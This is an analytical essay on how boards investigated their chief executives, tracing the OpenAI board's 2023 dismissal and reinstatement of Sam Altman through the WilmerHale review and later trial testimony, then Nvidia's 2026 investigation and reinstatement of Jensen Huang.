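The board announced that it no longer had confidence in Altman. It said it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples, and AI Business reports that it offered no further explanation even when OpenAI's executives asked for one. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

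By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and sources told reporters that the board was willing to have him back. Altman told investors that he would want a new board and a new governance structure, according to Fortune (2023).

On Sunday Altman went back to OpenAI's headquarters, but the talks failed. Murati had moved to rehire him (Fortune, 2023), and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.

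By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that Altman and Brockman return and that the whole board resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired three days earlier, also publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

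Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal in principle. Altman would return as chief executive, and Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo as the other members. Axios reported in *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. When Altman formally returned on 29 November, OpenAI said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that an independent committee would oversee a review.

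Altman did not get everything he might have wanted, since he was off the board and D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, stayed on it. But the others who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

### Who could force the board to do anything

Almost none of this pressure had legal force. Investors in an ordinary start-up usually have board seats or votes, but OpenAI's investors had neither. Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of the operating company but could not remove any directors of the nonprofit that controlled it.

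Some investors considered suing the board. Paul Weitzel, a law professor, thought they would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to bring one, according to Tong, Hu and Godoy in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*. The business judgment rule favored the directors, who owed their duties to the nonprofit rather than to investors. Another law professor, Minor Myers, said employees had more leverage than investors.

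The employees had no vote, but they could leave. California, where OpenAI is based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit believable, because even people reluctant to leave a well-paid job could now expect to do similar work with the same colleagues.

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in jeopardy, according to *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor). Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. If the 770 employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, although other shareholders could sell too. Thrive Capital, the lead buyer, was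 also leading investors' efforts to bring Altman back. Once he returned, the sale was set to go ahead again, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark).

It is unclear how much the money mattered. Toner thinks some employees signed because of it, some because they loved their teams, and some because they feared retaliation if Altman returned and found their names missing. Because almost everyone signed within a day, in front of their managers and colleagues, the letter is weak evidence of what each of them thought about Altman's honesty, but strong evidence that the company would have had trouble operating without him.

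The three directors who held out were still a majority of the four who remained, so they could legally have kept Shear and let everyone leave. According to the staff letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". As a statement about nonprofit law, this is less strange than it seemed to the many readers who found it outrageous. A charity's directors may sometimes have to let its business fail if keeping it alive would defeat the charity's purpose. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia law blog, points out that the nonprofit's founding document committed it to developing AI technology that benefits the public. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that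 press coverage should have focused on the nonprofit and its charitable purposes rather than on Altman.

But after Microsoft's offer, the collapse of OpenAI would not have served that purpose well. The directors could keep control of OpenAI, but they could not stop its researchers from leaving. Those researchers would probably have built similar models at an ordinary corporation, with no nonprofit overseeing them. Even a director who still distrusted Altman could reasonably have preferred a deal that kept the nonprofit in charge and included an investigation.

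The board had also weakened its own position. It had understandably kept its plan secret so that Altman could not block the vote, but it then had no explanation ready for 770 people who had to decide whom to believe. It had apparently not secured Murati's support either. Market Basket's directors lost a similar fight in 2014, when employees walked out over the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas.

### How the new board set up the review

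The new board formed a committee of Taylor and Summers, leaving out its third member, D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and was therefore a witness. The committee interviewed several law firms and on 8 December hired WilmerHale, where Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work.

Taylor and Summers had played no part in the dismissal, and they have said that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. But they joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had named Taylor as a director the employees wanted. Nobody has shown that either man was biased. The greater difficulty was that the company had already rehired Altman, which left the committee with much less freedom than a committee that investigates before the board decides. If it had concluded that he had to go, it would have risked a second revolt by the same employees,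 and Microsoft's offer to them might still have been open.

Altman ran the company throughout the review. He welcomed it and acknowledged "real misunderstandings" with directors. OpenAI later wrote that many employees had cooperated, but its published summary contains nothing about how the lawyers protected witnesses who criticised him. If Toner is right that people feared Altman, some of them may have told WilmerHale less than they had told the old board in October.

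WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and read more than 30,000 documents. It examined concerns brought to the old board and issues it identified itself, and it briefed the committee several times. This was a substantial amount of work for three months, though Covington's lawyers held far more interviews at Uber.

### What WilmerHale found

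On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review's findings that was only a few paragraphs long. The committee that hired the lawyers released the summary, so it is the client's account of what they concluded.

According to the summary, a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the dismissal. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That helps the old directors, because some people suspected them of hiding their real motive. But it does not establish that Altman misled them, because the statement would accurately describe their reasons even if they sincerely but wrongly believed that he had.

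WilmerHale found that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. Sutskever may have thought Altman was releasing products too quickly, as newspapers had reported in November, but WilmerHale concluded that this was not why the board acted.

The summary rules out some subjects as the source of the board's decision, but Altman's honesty with the board is not among them. Toner alleges that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A director could dismiss a chief executive over that without believing that any product was dangerous, because her complaint would be that she could no longer tell whether the products were safe.

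WilmerHale criticised the old board's procedure, finding that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the board's statement, which claimed a "deliberative review process" and which WilmerHale called accurate about the decision and the reasons for it. Perhaps the lawyers thought that several weeks of private discussion counted as deliberation but not as a full inquiry. The directors had two executives' accounts and some documents, but they had not asked Altman to respond to the whole pattern of alleged conduct. Delaware law did not require them to hear him first, but they might have learned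 something useful from his answers, and they would have had a better reply to employees who thought the dismissal unfair.

### "Within its broad discretion" and "did not mandate removal"

The last finding has caused the most confusion. WilmerHale found that the board "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but also that "his conduct did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, interpreted this as absolving the board while also finding that it should not have dismissed him.

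The second half of that reading goes too far, because boards can do many things they are not required to do. Suppose Marsh, the imaginary chief executive, misread the safety panel's email. Her board can dismiss her because it has lost confidence in her, or keep her and have the panel report directly to the directors. Both decisions are within its discretion, and her conduct does not mandate removal.

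The same could be true if Marsh had lied. The law rarely obliges a board to dismiss anyone, and directors might keep a dishonest chief executive if they thought losing her would do more damage. So a finding that conduct "did not mandate removal" does not establish whether Altman lied. The summary does not define "mandate" or give the standard WilmerHale applied. Some people have argued that the firm cannot have found any lies, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal, but this assumes that the firm used the word in that sense.

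The wording leaves the most important questions open:

- whether Altman told directors things that were false
- whether he knew that they were false
- whether a sensible board with the same evidence would have dismissed him

The committee presumably heard the lawyers' views on at least some of these. It expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire them, which the board did. The summary does not attribute the committee's judgment to WilmerHale.

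Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith", according to O'Brien and Hadero. This went slightly further than the published summary, which does not use those words. They matter because bad faith would have breached the directors' duty of loyalty.

### A report that may never have existed

OpenAI published no interview notes, no list of the incidents that had worried the old board and no account of Altman's answers. News reports in March 2024 said that it had not released the full report, and most readers assumed that one existed. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation of Altman published in April 2026 found that the review had not produced a written report. The summary is consistent with that, since it describes briefings to the committee and never mentions one.

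OpenAI had an obvious reason to avoid a written report, since Musk had sued it shortly before the review ended. But it could have published more detail without naming anyone, as Uber did with its recommendations and HP did with its finding about expenses.

Taylor and Summers received WilmerHale's briefings, but Summers left the board in November 2025 after a congressional committee released his emails with Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025). If no more detailed written record exists, a director who joined later and wanted to compare a new complaint about Altman with an old one would have to ask Taylor or get WilmerHale's notes, if the firm kept any.

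### Changes to the board and its rules

OpenAI announced several changes along with the summary. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict of interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created more committees, including one on mission and strategy.

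The hotline may be the most useful of the announced changes, because the old directors had depended on two executives who decided to confide in them. Its value depends on who reads the complaints, which OpenAI did not specify in the announcement. A stronger conflicts policy might help with one of Toner's allegations, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. None of the changes explicitly covered what a chief executive must tell directors, which was the issue behind the dismissal, though the new guidelines may have addressed it.

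### Replies from both sides

Altman told reporters in March that he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company. He also apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley wished the new board well, but said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

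In May the two women stood by their decision in The Economist and wrote that senior leaders had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Toner then gave examples in her podcast interview. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and she repeated the allegations about the Startup Fund and the safety processes. She also said that Altman could always explain away a single incident, but that after years of such incidents the four directors could not believe what he told them.

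Some of these allegations are stronger than others. Records could settle whether Altman told the board about the fund or about ChatGPT. The executives' complaints are harder to judge from outside, and Toner says the two executives have since tried to minimise them. She also said Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had fired him, but its co-founder Paul Graham has said "fired" is the wrong word.

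Taylor replied that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He repeated WilmerHale's finding that the decision to dismiss Altman had not been about product safety, finances or statements to outsiders, and pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Neither the finding nor the employees' support rebuts the allegation that Altman misled the board.

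He and Summers responded more directly in their own article in The Economist, which Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) describes. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That helps explain why Altman might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, though a board would usually expect to hear about a new product before the public did. They also wrote that in six months they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They were well placed to judge how he treated them, but their experience is weak evidence about what he told Toner and her colleagues, because a chief executive whose last board dismissed him for a lack of candor has every reason to be careful with the next one.

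## What witnesses said under oath about the OpenAI dismissal

The most detailed evidence about Altman's dismissal came out in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024. He sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Michigan Public (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

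The jurors answered only questions about timing, as the verdict form in The Decoder (2026) shows. A full verdict would not have decided whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable assets. Musk's lawyers cited the dismissal as evidence that OpenAI's own board had not trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

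No court has decided whether Altman misled the board. But several people who were there have described the events under oath and answered questions from both sides' lawyers, which makes their accounts better evidence than a podcast interview. Sworn testimony is most useful for establishing what a witness personally saw, heard or believed. If a witness repeats a colleague's story, the testimony can establish that the colleague told it, but the story may still be wrong.

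### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony outside court, on 1 October 2025, almost two years after he told Altman of his dismissal. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors in 2023 when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

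Ilya Sutskever testified that he sent the board his memo criticising Altman as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. His lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo but had not given it to Musk's lawyers.

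Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman came from Murati, as did several of its claims. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, again relying on Murati and without asking Brockman. He testified that checking had not occurred to him and that he "fully believed" her.

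The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on this, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors.

Some of his evidence was first-hand. He testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He gave this as an example of lying, although people also contradict themselves because they change their minds or don't want to disappoint anyone.

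The directors had complaints from two senior executives, Sutskever and Murati, but the two accounts were not fully independent. Much of what Sutskever told the directors came from Murati, so any mistake she made could appear in both. Sutskever now says that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", but he did not withdraw the allegations. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one episode he had not checked, he said no.

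Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it was not feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters reports that he told the court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. That suggests a longer campaign than his deposition, in which he said that he wrote the memo at the directors' request and that "planning" was the wrong word for the earlier period. By either account, he wanted Altman gone long before he wrote the memo, so the directors had good reason to check it.

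Sutskever's financial interests probably make his allegations against Altman more believable. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had reasons to help OpenAI, but his memo did not help it. He also called the old board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. That criticism did help OpenAI, so it deserves a little more caution. He also runs a rival AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

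### Murati and the legal clearance

OpenAI and Microsoft had created a Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed potentially risky models before release. It was separate from the board of directors. On 6 May 2026, jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Murati described a conversation with Altman about this panel.

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the panel. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." She said she made sure the panel reviewed the model, to be safe. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand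 This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

This is the strongest testimony about any single falsehood, because Murati spoke to both Altman and Kwon herself. But she could not know what Altman believed. Kwon might have told him something different earlier, or Altman might have misunderstood a lawyer's answer. Sutskever's memo described the episode under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati, but Sutskever never spoke about it to Kwon, the obvious person to ask.

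The witnesses also disagree about the panel's review of GPT-4 Turbo. Helen Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without the panel's review, while Sutskever said he did not know whether the panel had reviewed it. Murati and Toner could both be right if the panel reviewed the model after its release. Otherwise one of them is mistaken, and the panel's records should show which.

Murati's broader complaint was that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had put some of her complaints in writing on 30 September 2022, in a document she apparently shared with him. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people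 was causing chaos, and that she did not want to hear Altman's concerns from others. She wrote this more than a year before the dismissal, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. But it describes a disorganised and indirect manager, a much less serious charge than lying.

Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Over the weekend after the dismissal, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours about whether he could return, and she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Toner testified scathingly that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

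Murati's behavior is easier to understand if she distrusted Altman but thought OpenAI would collapse without him. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing the letter, according to Fortune (2026). According to a press report on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. At least these three people signed for reasons other than confidence in Altman's honesty.

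Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another competitor, so she might benefit if people trusted OpenAI less. But her 2022 document shows that she was unhappy with Altman long before she had her own company.

### What the directors said they did not know

Musk's lawyers played Toner's video deposition on the same day as Murati's. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. She repeated her 2024 allegation that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said that the directors also did not know about GPT-4's release beforehand, and that she learned Microsoft had released a version without the safety panel's approval. In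 November 2023, Altman told the directors that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

Toner was a director, so she is a good witness to what Altman told the board and when. She is a weaker witness to Microsoft's release, which she learned about afterwards, and to Altman's reasons for not mentioning something. She acknowledged that the safety panel had become "less slapdash" over time.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, supports her on ChatGPT. Zilis, who served from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication". She is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Taylor and Summers's 2024 reply was about how much the launch mattered, so the claim that the board heard late looks fairly solid.

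Zilis also had a bad feeling about a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. She called it "super out of left field". But both men had disclosed their interests, and neither voted on the deal. The proposal may be a reason to question Altman's judgment, but he did tell the directors what they needed to know about his conflict of interest.

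Jurors saw Tasha McCauley's deposition the next day. She said that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described a "toxic culture" in which employees copied Altman's dishonesty, but here she was relying on what the board was hearing from others.

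McCauley also testified about Altman's attempt to remove Toner over her 2023 paper. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Altman had misstated her view on the matter. McCauley knows what her view was, but only the person Altman was speaking to can say first-hand what he claimed. There was nothing wrong with his wanting Toner to leave. Sutskever testified that he had once supported the idea and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to have published the paper.

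Toner and McCauley have their reputations at stake, since many people blamed them for nearly destroying OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer also suggested that Toner was too close to Anthropic, asking Sutskever about her association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever then testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. He did not know which side approached the other first, and the talks ended very quickly. Since they took place after the board had dismissed Altman, they are weak evidence about why it did so.

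### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted him with criticism from Murati, Sutskever, Toner and others. DW reports that Molo asked Altman whether he had misled people in business. Altman first said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo repeated the question, Altman answered, "I do not think so."

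Altman had the largest stake in the outcome of any witness, because Musk wanted the court to remove him from his job. A broad question of this kind is also a poor way to find out what happened in 2023, because hardly anyone would answer yes and a no is compatible with almost any version of events. To judge Murati's account, one would need to know what Altman remembered Kwon telling him and whether either man had written it down.

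Bret Taylor, who supervised WilmerHale's review with Summers, testified on the same day. DW's account of his testimony covers a takeover offer for OpenAI from a consortium led by Musk's company xAI, which is unrelated to the review. Sutskever, whom the lawyers had interviewed, spoke briefly about the review. He knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but said he had been too far removed to assess the investigation.

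### The specific allegations

The table lists the main allegations that Altman was not candid, including one that Toner made only in her 2024 podcast interview. "General denial" refers to Altman's answers to Molo. OpenAI's published summary of the review describes no individual incidents, so the last column gives the most closely related statement from the summary.

| Allegation | Who makes it | Supporting document | Reply | Review summary |
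|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media | Toner; Zilis also describes a lack of communication | None cited | Taylor and Summers: it was a research project | Not mentioned |
| The board did not know about GPT-4's release beforehand | Toner | None cited | General denial | Not mentioned |
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety panel | Murati; Sutskever, relying on her | Screenshots from Murati in Sutskever's memo | General denial | Says product safety was not the reason for the dismissal |
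| Altman told the board that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Toner | None cited | General denial | Says product safety was not the reason for the dismissal |
| Altman misstated McCauley's view on removing Toner | McCauley; Toner in 2024 | None cited | In 2024 he regretted how he had handled a dispute with a former director | Not mentioned |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner in 2024 | None cited | General denial | Not mentioned, but OpenAI tightened its conflicts policy |
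| Altman told executives conflicting things | Sutskever and Murati | Sutskever's memo; Murati's 2022 complaints | General denial | Mentions management problems |

Most of these allegations concern what Altman told the board, but the best-documented ones concern what he told his executives. Misleading Murati about a legal opinion would be serious, but the board's public complaint was that Altman had not been candid with the board itself. However, if Murati had believed Altman, she could have repeated his mistake or lie to the board in good faith.

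### Whether safety was the reason

Much of the testimony is about safety reviews, but this does not necessarily contradict WilmerHale's finding that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, because the directors could distrust Altman without thinking any product was dangerous. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati called her criticism "completely management related", though her main example was about a safety review.

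Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit boards, drew the same distinction. Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning seems right, but his opinion is no evidence that Altman did any of this, because he was charging $1,500 an hour and relying on assumptions Molo had supplied.

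The directors were thinking about safety, although the review's finding could be misread to suggest otherwise. McCauley testified that they increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Directors might forgive a chief executive for giving them wrong information about office leases, but these directors thought they were responsible for a technology that could do enormous harm, and they were relying on Altman to tell them how risky it was. Safety was probably a large part of why his honesty mattered so much to them.

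The difference in emphasis may also reflect who asked the questions. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, which gave them a strong reason to dwell on skipped safety reviews. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers had to remind the parties that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyers handed him documents they had already highlighted, while OpenAI's lawyer spent much of her time on what he had failed to verify. WilmerHale's lawyers were not trying to win a lawsuit, and they spoke to witnesses within months of the events, but those witnesses were not under oath and some of them worked for Altman.

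The testimony mostly supports WilmerHale's criticism of the board's procedure. Four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November, the day before they told him, according to Field. They were dismissing him for a lack of candor, and Kwon could have told them whether one of the most specific examples, about GPT-4 Turbo, was true. They could have asked Kwon first, even though a call might have alerted Altman.

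## Nvidia's investigation and reinstatement of Jensen Huang

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without investigating first. Three years later, Nvidia's board opened an investigation into its chief executive, accepted his resignation and reinstated him before the investigators had finished.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies such as OpenAI use to train and run their models. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and had led it ever since. US export controls restrict what it can sell to China. In 2024 Commerce Department officials began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that they suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). By early November 2026 Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had become public.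 US intelligence suspects her of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026). No charges in the Megaspeed case are public.

### Sixteen days in November

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors, with outside lawyers, would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The board said it had confidence in him and "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised". Two days later, Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US Attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

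The board's confidence in Huang lasted about three days. *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board met late on Wednesday 11 November to discuss removing him, after The Wall Street Journal had reported that the board was preparing to fire him. The outcome was not publicly known the next morning, but the board had accepted Huang's resignation on the 11th, according to a securities filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026).

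Nvidia announced on Thursday 12 November that Huang had resigned as chief executive and from the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and the board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. It also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a director since 1993.

On 17 November, Jones opened Nvidia's quarterly earnings call by telling investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On Monday 23 November, the company announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and a director, with immediate effect. Jones stayed on as chair, and the board said that the investigation would continue to its conclusion.

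### An assurance before the investigation

The board vouched for Huang on 8 November, before it had hired Kim. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) criticised that order of events. Employees and investors were likely to take "no reason to believe" as reassurance, although it is literally a modest claim, since directors who have not yet looked for evidence will rarely have any. The board had to say something before markets opened on Monday, but it could have simply said that it was investigating and had reached no conclusion.

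The assurance also covered more than the board could easily have known. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The smuggling may have nothing to do with his relationship, so his testimony does not prove the board wrong. But several senators treat the smuggling itself as damage to national security, and the board had not limited its assurance to leaks through Huang.

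Huang still ran the company for the first three days of the investigation. ABC News' *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations* (2026) reports that the company said he "is committed to continuing to lead NVIDIA". Anyone Kim's team wanted to interview therefore worked for Huang and had just read that the directors had confidence in him.

Nobody inside Nvidia was in a good position to run the inquiry. The company had no board chair and no head of compliance when it started (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*). The general counsel, Tim Teter, was a likely witness. Unnamed officials said that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised by Public Trust Tracker. Teter has since testified that he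 did not know about Huang's relationship. The board hired an outside firm within two days, which was one of its better decisions.

### The investigators and their clients

In its three statements about the investigation, the board has not named the committee's members, described a written mandate or promised to publish the findings. The one-sentence announcement of Kim's appointment describes his clients as "the independent members" of the board, although according to the statement of 23 November, the committee hired him. This may be loose drafting, but the client's identity matters because the client decides what the lawyers examine and whether anyone else may read the results.

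The investigation's announced scope is also narrow. The board said it was investigating because of reports about a foreign intelligence effort, and it promised to examine "all available information". It did not say that the investigators would look at what Huang had told the directors, at Nvidia's compliance with export controls, or at a relationship with an employee that became public a few days later. Kim may well have a broader mandate than the board announced. If not, the investigation could end, as Covington's did at Uber, without answering the most important question about the chief executive.

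Critics have paid more attention to how long the directors have served. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, list the ten who voted:

| Director | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Stevens | 1993 | Early investor in Nvidia |
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Early investor in Nvidia |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | Former chief executive of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software |
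| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Former chief financial officer of Synopsys |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former executive at PepsiCo and the National Football League |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former Eli Lilly executive |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | Engineering professor |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Former Taco Bell executive |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | 2026 | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs |

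Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve at most eight years, after which they are no longer really independent. Half of Nvidia's directors are past that limit, and three had served alongside Huang for 33 years. But the limit is only a rule of thumb. The directors who had known Huang longest accepted his resignation three days after declaring their confidence in him, which suggests they could act against a friend. The five newer directors joined them in voting to reinstate him.

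Neal, the lead independent director, raises a more specific concern because he has advised Nvidia on "various governance matters", according to his official biography. If Kim's team had to examine legal advice that Cooley gave the company, Neal would be helping to judge his own former firm. Nobody has reported that the investigation covers such advice or that Neal sits on the committee. But a court refused to rely on Oracle's committee because of ties that looked weaker than Neal's, so the board would have been wise to name the members.

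The vote of 23 November probably harmed the committee's independence more than any of these ties. It was unanimous, so every member of the committee took part. A finding that Huang had deceived the directors would have helped them before the vote, because it would have explained what they had missed, but after the vote it would show that they had publicly misjudged him.

### Why Huang resigned

The company gave no reason for the resignation on 12 November, and securities rules did not require one. Several explanations have appeared since.

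Huang testified under oath on 3 December that his resignation was voluntary and linked it to his relationship with a company employee. He told the senators that the board "did not ask me to leave". Huamani and Chan instead link the resignation to his admission of an affair with the suspected spy. Wired reported that the directors were mainly concerned that he had been untruthful with them. Semafor reported that at least one director had pressed him to resign before the meeting of 11 November. Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026) reports that, according to one of Semafor's sources, someone had warned Huang to prepare his resignation or possibly be fired.

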